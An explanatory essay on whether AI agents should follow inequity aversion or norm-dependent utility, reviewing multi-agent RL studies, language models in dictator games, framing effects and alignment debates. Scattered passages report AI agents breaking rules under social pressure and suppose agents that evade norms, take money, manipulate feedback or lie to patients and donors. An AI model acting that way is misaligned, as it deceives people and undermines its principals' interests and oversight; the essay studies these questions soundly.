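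In one game, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. The group therefore does best if everyone plants the same colour, but half of the agents get more reward from red berries and half from green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more reward on average, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. Some settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Early chance patterns of planting and punishing grew into a self-sustaining norm.

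This design has a practical advantage over inequity aversion because an agent that learns from punishment only has to see who punishes whom, whereas an inequity-averse agent has to know how much reward the others are getting. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that human drivers can honk at a self-driving car but cannot broadcast their rewards to it. But the method is fragile. In a second game, based on Cleanup, the gains faded unless the researchers stopped the classifier from learning after a certain point, possibly because it lost the ability to classify offences that no longer occurred.

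More recent work addresses both problems. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) is about social preferences for agents that cannot observe others' rewards, and *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) is about agents that infer a group's rules statistically.

The agents in Vinitsky's study still differ from Krupka and Weber's norm-follower. They receive intrinsic reward for punishing as the group does, and they comply to avoid being punished. An agent with norm-dependent utility would lose reward by acting inappropriately even if nobody saw the act.

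### Rules and outcomes in the same games

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) rewarded some agents for following a rule and others based on outcomes. Both groups used the same learning algorithm. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds of a game, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
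|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs / their sum) |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents always cooperated with one another. They also cooperated with the selfish agent, which exploited them in every run.

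The equality agent always defected against the selfish agent, because mutual defection gives both 2 points, while cooperating with a defector gives unequal payoffs. But two equality agents also defected against each other in half of the runs, and an equality agent exploited the cooperative agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to incomplete learning, since longer runs slowly led to full cooperation. The equality reward does little to steer agents towards cooperation, because mutual defection and mutual cooperation both score 1, the highest possible value. An agent with the full inequity-averse utility function would also value its own payoff and so prefer 3 points each to 2.

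The deontological agent's reward also leaves out its own payoff. Its rule allows it to defect against a partner who has just defected, and a person with norm-dependent utility would do so, because defecting pays more and breaks no norm. The artificial agent scores zero in that situation whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to protect itself. The selfish agent exploits it because the reward omits money, so the result is weak evidence that norm-followers are easy to exploit.

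Tennant and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other games, one in which only greed tempts players to defect and another in which only fear does. The utilitarian agent and the two rule-based agents again cooperated with one another every time. In all three games, cooperating always raises the total payoff, so a concern for the total and a rule to cooperate lead to the same action. Similarly, ordinary giving in the dictator game cannot separate inequity aversion from norm compliance, because both motives lead people to give.

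### Language models as dictators

Language models differ from these agents because nobody writes their motive as a formula. They learn from large amounts of human text and then from further training, and researchers test them much as they test people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), for example, a model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

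Gifts from language models are even harder to interpret than human ones. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), models divide $100 after being called a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the question. A model that gives more after being called generous may simply be following instructions. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) criticise many earlier studies of models in dictator games for overlooking the system prompt and ignoring how much small changes of wording can alter the results. Bardsley's suspicion that dictators do what the experimenter seems to want applies even more strongly to models, because their developers train them to do what users ask.

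Both dictator games allow only giving. A limited search found no experiment in which a language model could also take from the recipient, so nobody appears to have tested whether List's result holds for models.

There is more evidence on wording, but it comes from other games. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026) reported results for 82 models from 11 families. Each model faced a vote in which its own interest conflicted with the group's, and it could not communicate with other voters. Each model received two logically equivalent descriptions of the vote, 20 times each. The models chose the second option in 4.3 per cent of runs when the description stressed the risk to the individual, and in 68.8 per cent when it stressed cooperation.

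A consistent preference over outcomes cannot explain such a large change, because the outcomes were the same. But the change is not yet evidence that the models follow norms. The wording may have changed which choice seemed appropriate, or it may have hinted at the desired answer. A model might also have failed to work out that the two descriptions were equivalent. Telling these explanations apart would require appropriateness ratings for both versions, as it does with people.

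Another result suggests that models respond strongly to anything that sounds like an instruction. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (October 2026) put a suggested value in the prompt for two social dilemmas. Models stayed closer to that value when the wording resembled an instruction than when it merely gave permission. The wording mattered more than which model was choosing, and a trivial change could turn a model that mostly ignored the suggestion into one that mostly followed it. A test with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendencies.

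### Do models know what people consider appropriate?

An agent with norm-dependent utility needs an appropriateness rating for every action it might take. Collecting these from people is slow, so an engineer might ask a language model to estimate them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (August 2025) tested such estimates against ratings from 555 Americans. The researchers combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, and about 40 people rated each from 0 to 9. The models predicted the average rating more accurately than individual people did.

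This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a norm-following agent, but the comparison favours the models because the target was the average rating. One person's rating contains that person's own opinions and mistakes, while a model trained on the writing of millions of people is more likely to produce something close to an average.

The estimates are less reliable across cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026) examined four models' estimates of how people in different societies would rate behaviour such as arguing at a party. The models made societies look more alike than they are and got some of the differences wrong. An agent that used these estimates would tend to apply one society's norms in another.

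Neither study covers the dictator game, and a limited search found no study that compares models' own ratings of giving and taking with those Krupka and Weber collected from people. Such a comparison would need few resources. It should mainly test whether a model, like people, rates taking $1 from a person who has $5 more harshly than giving $4 out of $10. A model that rated every action by how equal the result is could do well on average and still miss this difference.

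The norm may also depend on whether the dictator is a person or a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (January 2026), participants used Krupka and Weber's method to rate the choices of human dictators and of language models acting on a person's behalf. The ratings followed the familiar pattern, with a gift of 5 rated 1.53 points higher than giving nothing, and larger gifts rated lower than 5. But participants rated the language models' choices lower than the humans' choices. Ratings of human dictators may therefore be slightly wrong for an artificial one, even if the model predicts those ratings perfectly.

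Predicting a norm is also different from following it. Krupka and Weber's formula separates the ratings from the weight an agent gives them, so a model could estimate every rating correctly and still give them no weight in its own choices.

### Training a model on one utility function

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, can change that weight. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (July 2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other. Each version learned from examples of the best choices calculated under a different utility function. One function was purely selfish, and the other combined self-interest with the Kantian motive that van Leeuwen and Alger estimate in people.

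The method would work equally well with inequity aversion or norm-dependent utility, because it needs only a formula that ranks the choices. But the two functions in this study don't separate those motives, because Kantian utility depends on a hypothetical outcome and contains no ratings of what people find appropriate.

*MoralReason* (November 2025) comes closer to contrasting outcomes with rules. It used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of a model towards utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics, then tested them on cases outside the training data. The utilitarian and deontological versions moved clearly towards their targets. The change was less complete for the deontological version, which still scored 0.265 for agreement with utilitarianism and 0.079 for agreement with virtue ethics. Training towards virtue ethics had little effect, apparently because the original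 model already leaned that way.

These results suggest that the same model can learn to decide by either outcomes or rules, and can apply what it has learned to new cases. They do not show how either version would divide money, or whether the outcome-based version would choose the same way if the task changed from giving to taking.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that compares agents motivated by inequity aversion with otherwise identical agents motivated by norm compliance in situations with the same payoffs but different norms. Tennant and colleagues come closest, since their agents differ only in their rewards, but no two of their games have the same payoffs and different norms.

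Suppose two agents in such a test can each either keep $9 and leave another person $1, or split the money evenly, $5 each. One agent has a β of 0.4 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The other values its own money plus $2.50 for each point of appropriateness in Krupka and Weber's ratings.

| Agent | Standard game: $9 and $1 | Standard game: $5 each | Bully game: $9 and $1 | Bully game: $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
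| Inequity averse | 5.80 | 5.00 | 5.80 | 5.00 |
| Norm-following | 7.40 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.33 |

Both agents keep $9 in the standard game. In the bully game, where ending up with $9 means taking $4 from the other player, the inequity-averse agent still takes the $4, but the norm-following agent takes nothing.

An experiment is needed to find out how a trained model acts in situations it has not seen, because the formulas only determine the choices of agents that calculate them directly. Researchers could train some copies of one language model on choices that maximise the first formula and other copies on choices that maximise the second. The training examples would have to include some cases where the formulas disagree, because copies trained only on ordinary giving would learn much the same thing.

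The test would then use new pairs of situations with identical payoffs, such as giving and taking versions of the same division, or the same division described in different words. It should also include List's added option to take, and a rule-following task. Testing a third set of copies without the extra training would show how much the original model already responds to wording, which matters because the 82 models in the voting study changed their choices so much between equivalent descriptions. If an "inequity-averse" copy still gave more when the prompt mentioned taking, the training would have changed its choices without removing its sensitivity to wording.

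The ratings in the second formula should come from people, since a model's own estimates might miss the difference between giving and taking. Researchers can run a language model thousands of times at little cost, but repeated answers from one model are more like repeated choices by one person than choices by many people. They would therefore need to repeat the training with several different models before drawing conclusions about the motives.

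## Which human model should artificial agents copy?

Even if an experiment showed that a language model could learn either formula, an engineer would still have to decide whether to teach it inequity aversion, norm-dependent utility, a formula that contains both, or neither. Economists wrote these formulas to describe people, and even an accurate one may be a poor guide for a machine.

### One agent in three situations

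Suppose two agents each have $10 to divide with a stranger, and each calculates its choice directly from a formula. The first uses norm-dependent utility with the weights that Krupka and Weber estimated for their average dictator, 0.656 for each dollar and 1.858 for each point of appropriateness. The second uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a β of 0.6. Both play the standard game, the bully game, and a standard game with a silent exit, which lets the agent leave with all $10 before the recipient hears of the game.

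| Situation | Norm-following: all $10 | Norm-following: even split | Inequity averse: all $10 | Inequity averse: even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 5.07 | 4.90 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Bully game | 4.89 | 5.01 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Silent exit | 6.43 (by leaving) | 4.90 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

(The two formulas use different units, so the scores are comparable only within one agent.)

The norm-following agent keeps everything in the standard game, splits evenly in the bully game, and leaves the game when it has that option. The inequity-averse agent splits evenly in all three cases because the payoffs don't change.

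The first agent responds to context much as people do. It keeps a windfall but doesn't take $5 that a stranger already holds. It also copies people's evasions, because raters scored the silent exit as close to neutral and the agent therefore gains by not being asked. If an agent with the same formula handled someone's bills, it might put off opening a message from a tradesman who is about to ask for a fairer price.

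The formula makes the second agent consistent, but the agent looks kinder only because the engineer set its β to 0.6. With 0.387, the average that Nunnari and Pozzi found in human experiments, it would keep the $10 in all three situations.

The norm-following agent's good behaviour in the bully game is also fragile. An error of 0.07 points in a single rating would reverse it. Using the weights that Krupka and Weber obtained by pooling three experiments would also reverse it, because with those weights the agent keeps or takes everything in both games.

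### Inequity aversion

The best reason to choose inequity aversion is that an inequity-averse agent ranks divisions only by their payoffs. If someone renames the game, changes who starts with the money or adds an option to take, the agent still ranks the original divisions the same way. This matters for an agent that reads messages from strangers, some of whom will profit if it accepts their description of the situation.

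Current agents are easy to influence in this way. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared how often AI agents complied with a rule under different wordings and kinds of social pressure. In every model tested, agents complied more when the pressure came from the community, the industry or the media than in a baseline that cited government regulation. A stranger who can write to such an agent could therefore gain by choosing which authority to mention.

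But an agent that ignores descriptions also ignores who earned or owned the money. Suppose the agent has earned $2, the other person has earned $8, and the agent can take some of the other person's money. While the agent has less, each dollar it takes raises its utility by 1 + 2α, so it takes $3 and both end up with $5. Most people would call this stealing. In List's earnings version, two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took money.

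The formula also needs payoffs that the agent can see and compare. This is easy in a video game, where the programmer can show each agent the others' rewards, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Outside a game, an agent may not know what other people gain.

Even full information would not make the gains comparable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who avoids a little inconvenience by not wearing a mask and makes someone else severely ill. The illness should clearly count for more, but how much more is a moral judgement that utility theory cannot supply. An engineer who puts both payoffs on one scale has already made that judgement. Measuring payoffs in dollars hides the problem, because $5 may be lunch for one person and a day's wages for another.

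### Norm-dependent utility

The fullest defence of appropriateness as a guide for AI is *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Joel Leibo also helped to build the inequity-averse apple-picking agents of 2018. Leibo and colleagues think that many disagreements are permanent, and that societies survive them because norms, courts and legislatures keep conflict within bounds. They therefore object to a common picture of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, in which people share some deep goal and disagree only because they have misunderstood it. They think an AI system should instead learn what is appropriate in the place where it works.

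Their example of dividing a cake suggests what an inequity-averse agent would miss. Two people might cut it down the middle, let one cut and the other choose, give more to whoever deserves it, or give less to whoever is on a diet. In a later defence, *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that societies also differ over whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, while Fehr and Schmidt's formula includes only equal shares.

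This argument defends appropriateness, not Krupka and Weber's formula. In the 2024 theory, people mostly act by completing patterns learned from earlier situations, and a behaviour becomes a norm when a community regularly approves of it or punishes people for not doing it. A rating between −1 and 1 is one way to summarise this for a machine.

The main objection, which Leibo and colleagues accept, is that appropriate behaviour can be wrong. They write that there is "no neat mapping" from appropriate to morally good, and mention slavery, which many people once considered appropriate. They also cite research by Babcock and colleagues, who found that women volunteer for dull but necessary tasks at work more often than men, and are also asked to do so more often. An agent that followed the office norm when assigning such tasks would keep giving them to women. Leibo and colleagues would let each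 community shape the norms of its own AI systems within limits set by the wider society. Those limits help against a bad local norm, but not against one that the whole society shares.

A norm-following agent also needs a reliable rating for every action in every new situation. Language models can estimate these ratings, and *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* found that their estimates were good on average. GPT-5, from August 2025, explained 91 per cent of the variation in Americans' ratings. But single errors could be large. The earlier GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7 out of 9, while people rated it 6.4. On Krupka and Weber's scale, that is an error of about 0.8 points, more than ten times the error needed to reverse the agent's choice in the bully game. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the models in the study tended to make the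 same ones, so averaging their ratings would only partly solve the problem.

Ratings also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how the usual training methods fix people's judgements when they are collected, while people and the world keep changing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that these methods treat the judgements as if everyone shared them. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to learn continually from approval and disapproval. They recognise that a powerful system might manipulate this feedback, and propose decentralising it and making it robust.

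Ratings of people's choices may not apply to a machine's. The British raters in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* judged a language model's choices more harshly than a person's, and the difference was significant for eight of the eleven divisions.

This disapproval could make a norm-following agent greedier. The rating for an even split fell by 0.20 points and the rating for keeping everything by only 0.10, so the even split's advantage shrank by about 0.10 points, or 0.18 units of utility with Krupka and Weber's weights. In the bully game, the even split's utility was higher by only 0.12 units. If the ratings shifted by the same amounts there, which nobody has tested, the agent would take all $10.

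### Both terms

Carpenter and Robbett found that people act on both motives, so an engineer who wants a faithful copy might include both. But an agent with the average weights from their version without a timer (0.263 on a poorer partner's payoff and 26.5 cents for each point of appropriateness) would keep, take or leave with everything in all three situations. In the standard game, for example, it would value keeping all $10 at 7.16 and splitting evenly at 5.23. An agent with the weights of their strong altruists would split evenly. Both agents are accurate copies of people, and the data don't show which people to copy.

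A better argument for two terms is that each can correct the other's mistakes. Suppose an agent has an α and a β of 0.6 and also values each point of appropriateness at $2.83, the rate implied by Krupka and Weber's weights. When it can leave silently, leaving is worth about 3.80 and splitting evenly about 7.46, so its dislike of inequality keeps it from leaving when the norm alone would not.

The correction in the other direction is less reliable. In the earlier example, the agent earned $2 and can take $3 of the other person's $8. Taking the money raises the distributional part of its utility from −1.6 to 5, a gain of 6.6. If people rate taking it at −0.9 and leaving it alone at 0.9, the gap is 1.8 points. At $2.83 a point, following the norm is worth only $5.09, so the agent takes the money. It would refrain only if a point were worth more than about $3.67.

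In a weighted sum, enough money can outweigh any norm. At Krupka and Weber's price of $5.66, a faithful copy of their average dictator would choose a very inappropriate action over a very appropriate one for an extra $6. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness should instead be constraints, meaning limits on what an AI system may do however much it would gain. If honesty were one more term in the sum, they argue, a system that pursued good results would learn to lie for people's own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

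The same idea would solve the problem of the $8. An agent forbidden to take what someone else has earned will not take the $8, whatever its α, its β or the price of a point. The engineer must then specify who owns what, which is harder outside a laboratory, but no longer has to guess how large a theft the agent might find worthwhile.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider rewards that include other people's preferences and social norms, and call them a partial solution. An agent with such rewards gives weight to a norm but cannot question whether the norm deserves it, and many norms are oppressive. The researchers accept a single numerical reward for narrow jobs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration against another. A two-term formula might be good enough for such jobs.

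### Neither

All three formulas assume that an agent should behave like some person in a dictator game. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether what people choose can show what a machine ought to choose. Even a long record of choices cannot justify that inference, because people may have chosen from conviction, conformity, a whim or a misunderstanding. *The Specification Trap* argues that the problem remains if an engineer assumes a moral framework and uses the data only to estimate its parameters, as fitting a β or a γ would do, because nothing in the data justifies the framework.

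Most of Krupka and Weber's raters called an even split in the dictator game very appropriate, but few dictators in the standard version chose it. An agent could copy the raters' judgement or the dictators' conduct, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

Most agents are also not dictators, because the money they handle belongs to someone else. Suppose you ask an agent to buy a bicycle that is worth $300 to you. The seller would accept $200 but asks for $210, a price at which you gain $90 and the seller gains $10. If the agent applies Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the two gains with a β of 0.6, the deal scores 90 − 0.6 × 80 = 42. A price of $250 gives each of you $50 and scores 50, so the agent offers $40 more than the seller asked for. The agent is giving up your money, whereas β in the original model measures people's willingness to give up their own.

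Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its role. A good assistant, they say, doesn't presume to know what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and respects other people's values too. It might refuse to harm someone directly. The people a system affects should negotiate these standards. Where that is impractical, engineers could use standards those people would probably agree on.

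Some evidence suggests that people judge machines by role. In the second experiment of *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,505 Americans judged it, overall, about as appropriate for a language model to reject an ultimatum game offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. Raters seem to mind a machine dividing money more than refusing a bad deal, although the two experiments were run in different countries with different games.

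Copying whatever the user would have done is not a safe alternative, because people may behave differently when they delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. People acted more fairly in some bargaining games when they used a programmed agent, but other experiments found that delegation made them more selfish or more willing to cheat.

Kazeev and Phan agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that AI systems should not just satisfy preferences, but they distrust negotiation. If the parties hold bad values, even a fair negotiation may produce standards that reflect them. Where bribery is normal, for instance, a locally agreed standard might have an assistant arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan want lawfulness and honesty to come first, with negotiation only over what remains. Leibo and colleagues doubt that such a minimum can be neutral, because whoever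 writes it will bring in their own moral tradition.

There is also a more practical difficulty: dividing $10 as $9 and $1 is as honest and lawful as dividing it evenly.

Both divisions satisfy every constraint in the minimum that Kazeev and Phan propose, so that minimum doesn't determine which to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the choice to whoever negotiates the standard, and those people will have to argue about equality, ownership and need again. They can at least use the experiments to predict which divisions other people are likely to resent.

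### Predicting people or treating them well

Some artificial agents are built to predict people's choices. *General Social Agents* (2025) gave AI agents parameters for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion, and compared their choices with those of the human dictators in Charness and Rabin's experiments. As a check, it included agents with irrelevant traits, such as a fondness for taxidermy or swimming. Such a predictive agent succeeds when it matches people's choices, including selfish ones, so this test is right for a simulated customer but wrong for an assistant.

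A model can predict people's behavior well and still be a bad one for an agent to copy. An agent that copied the probabilities in Krupka and Weber's fitted model would take all of a stranger's money in the bully game about one time in four.

The better model for predicting people's behavior depends on whether the setting will change. If it stays the same, an economist can do well with distributional types, which helped Bruhin and colleagues predict who would repay trust. If someone is about to add an exit, an option to take or a new description, norm-dependent utility works better, provided that somebody has collected ratings for the new version. It accounts for evasions that people really use, which helps with prediction but makes it a worrying model for an agent's own conduct.

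One agent may need to do both jobs. An agent that raises money for a charity should expect people to avoid a request if they can, and to give more when told the money already belongs to the charity, as the students in Göttingen did. Whether the agent may falsely describe the money this way is a question about honesty, and a more accurate model of donors would only increase the incentive to mislead them.
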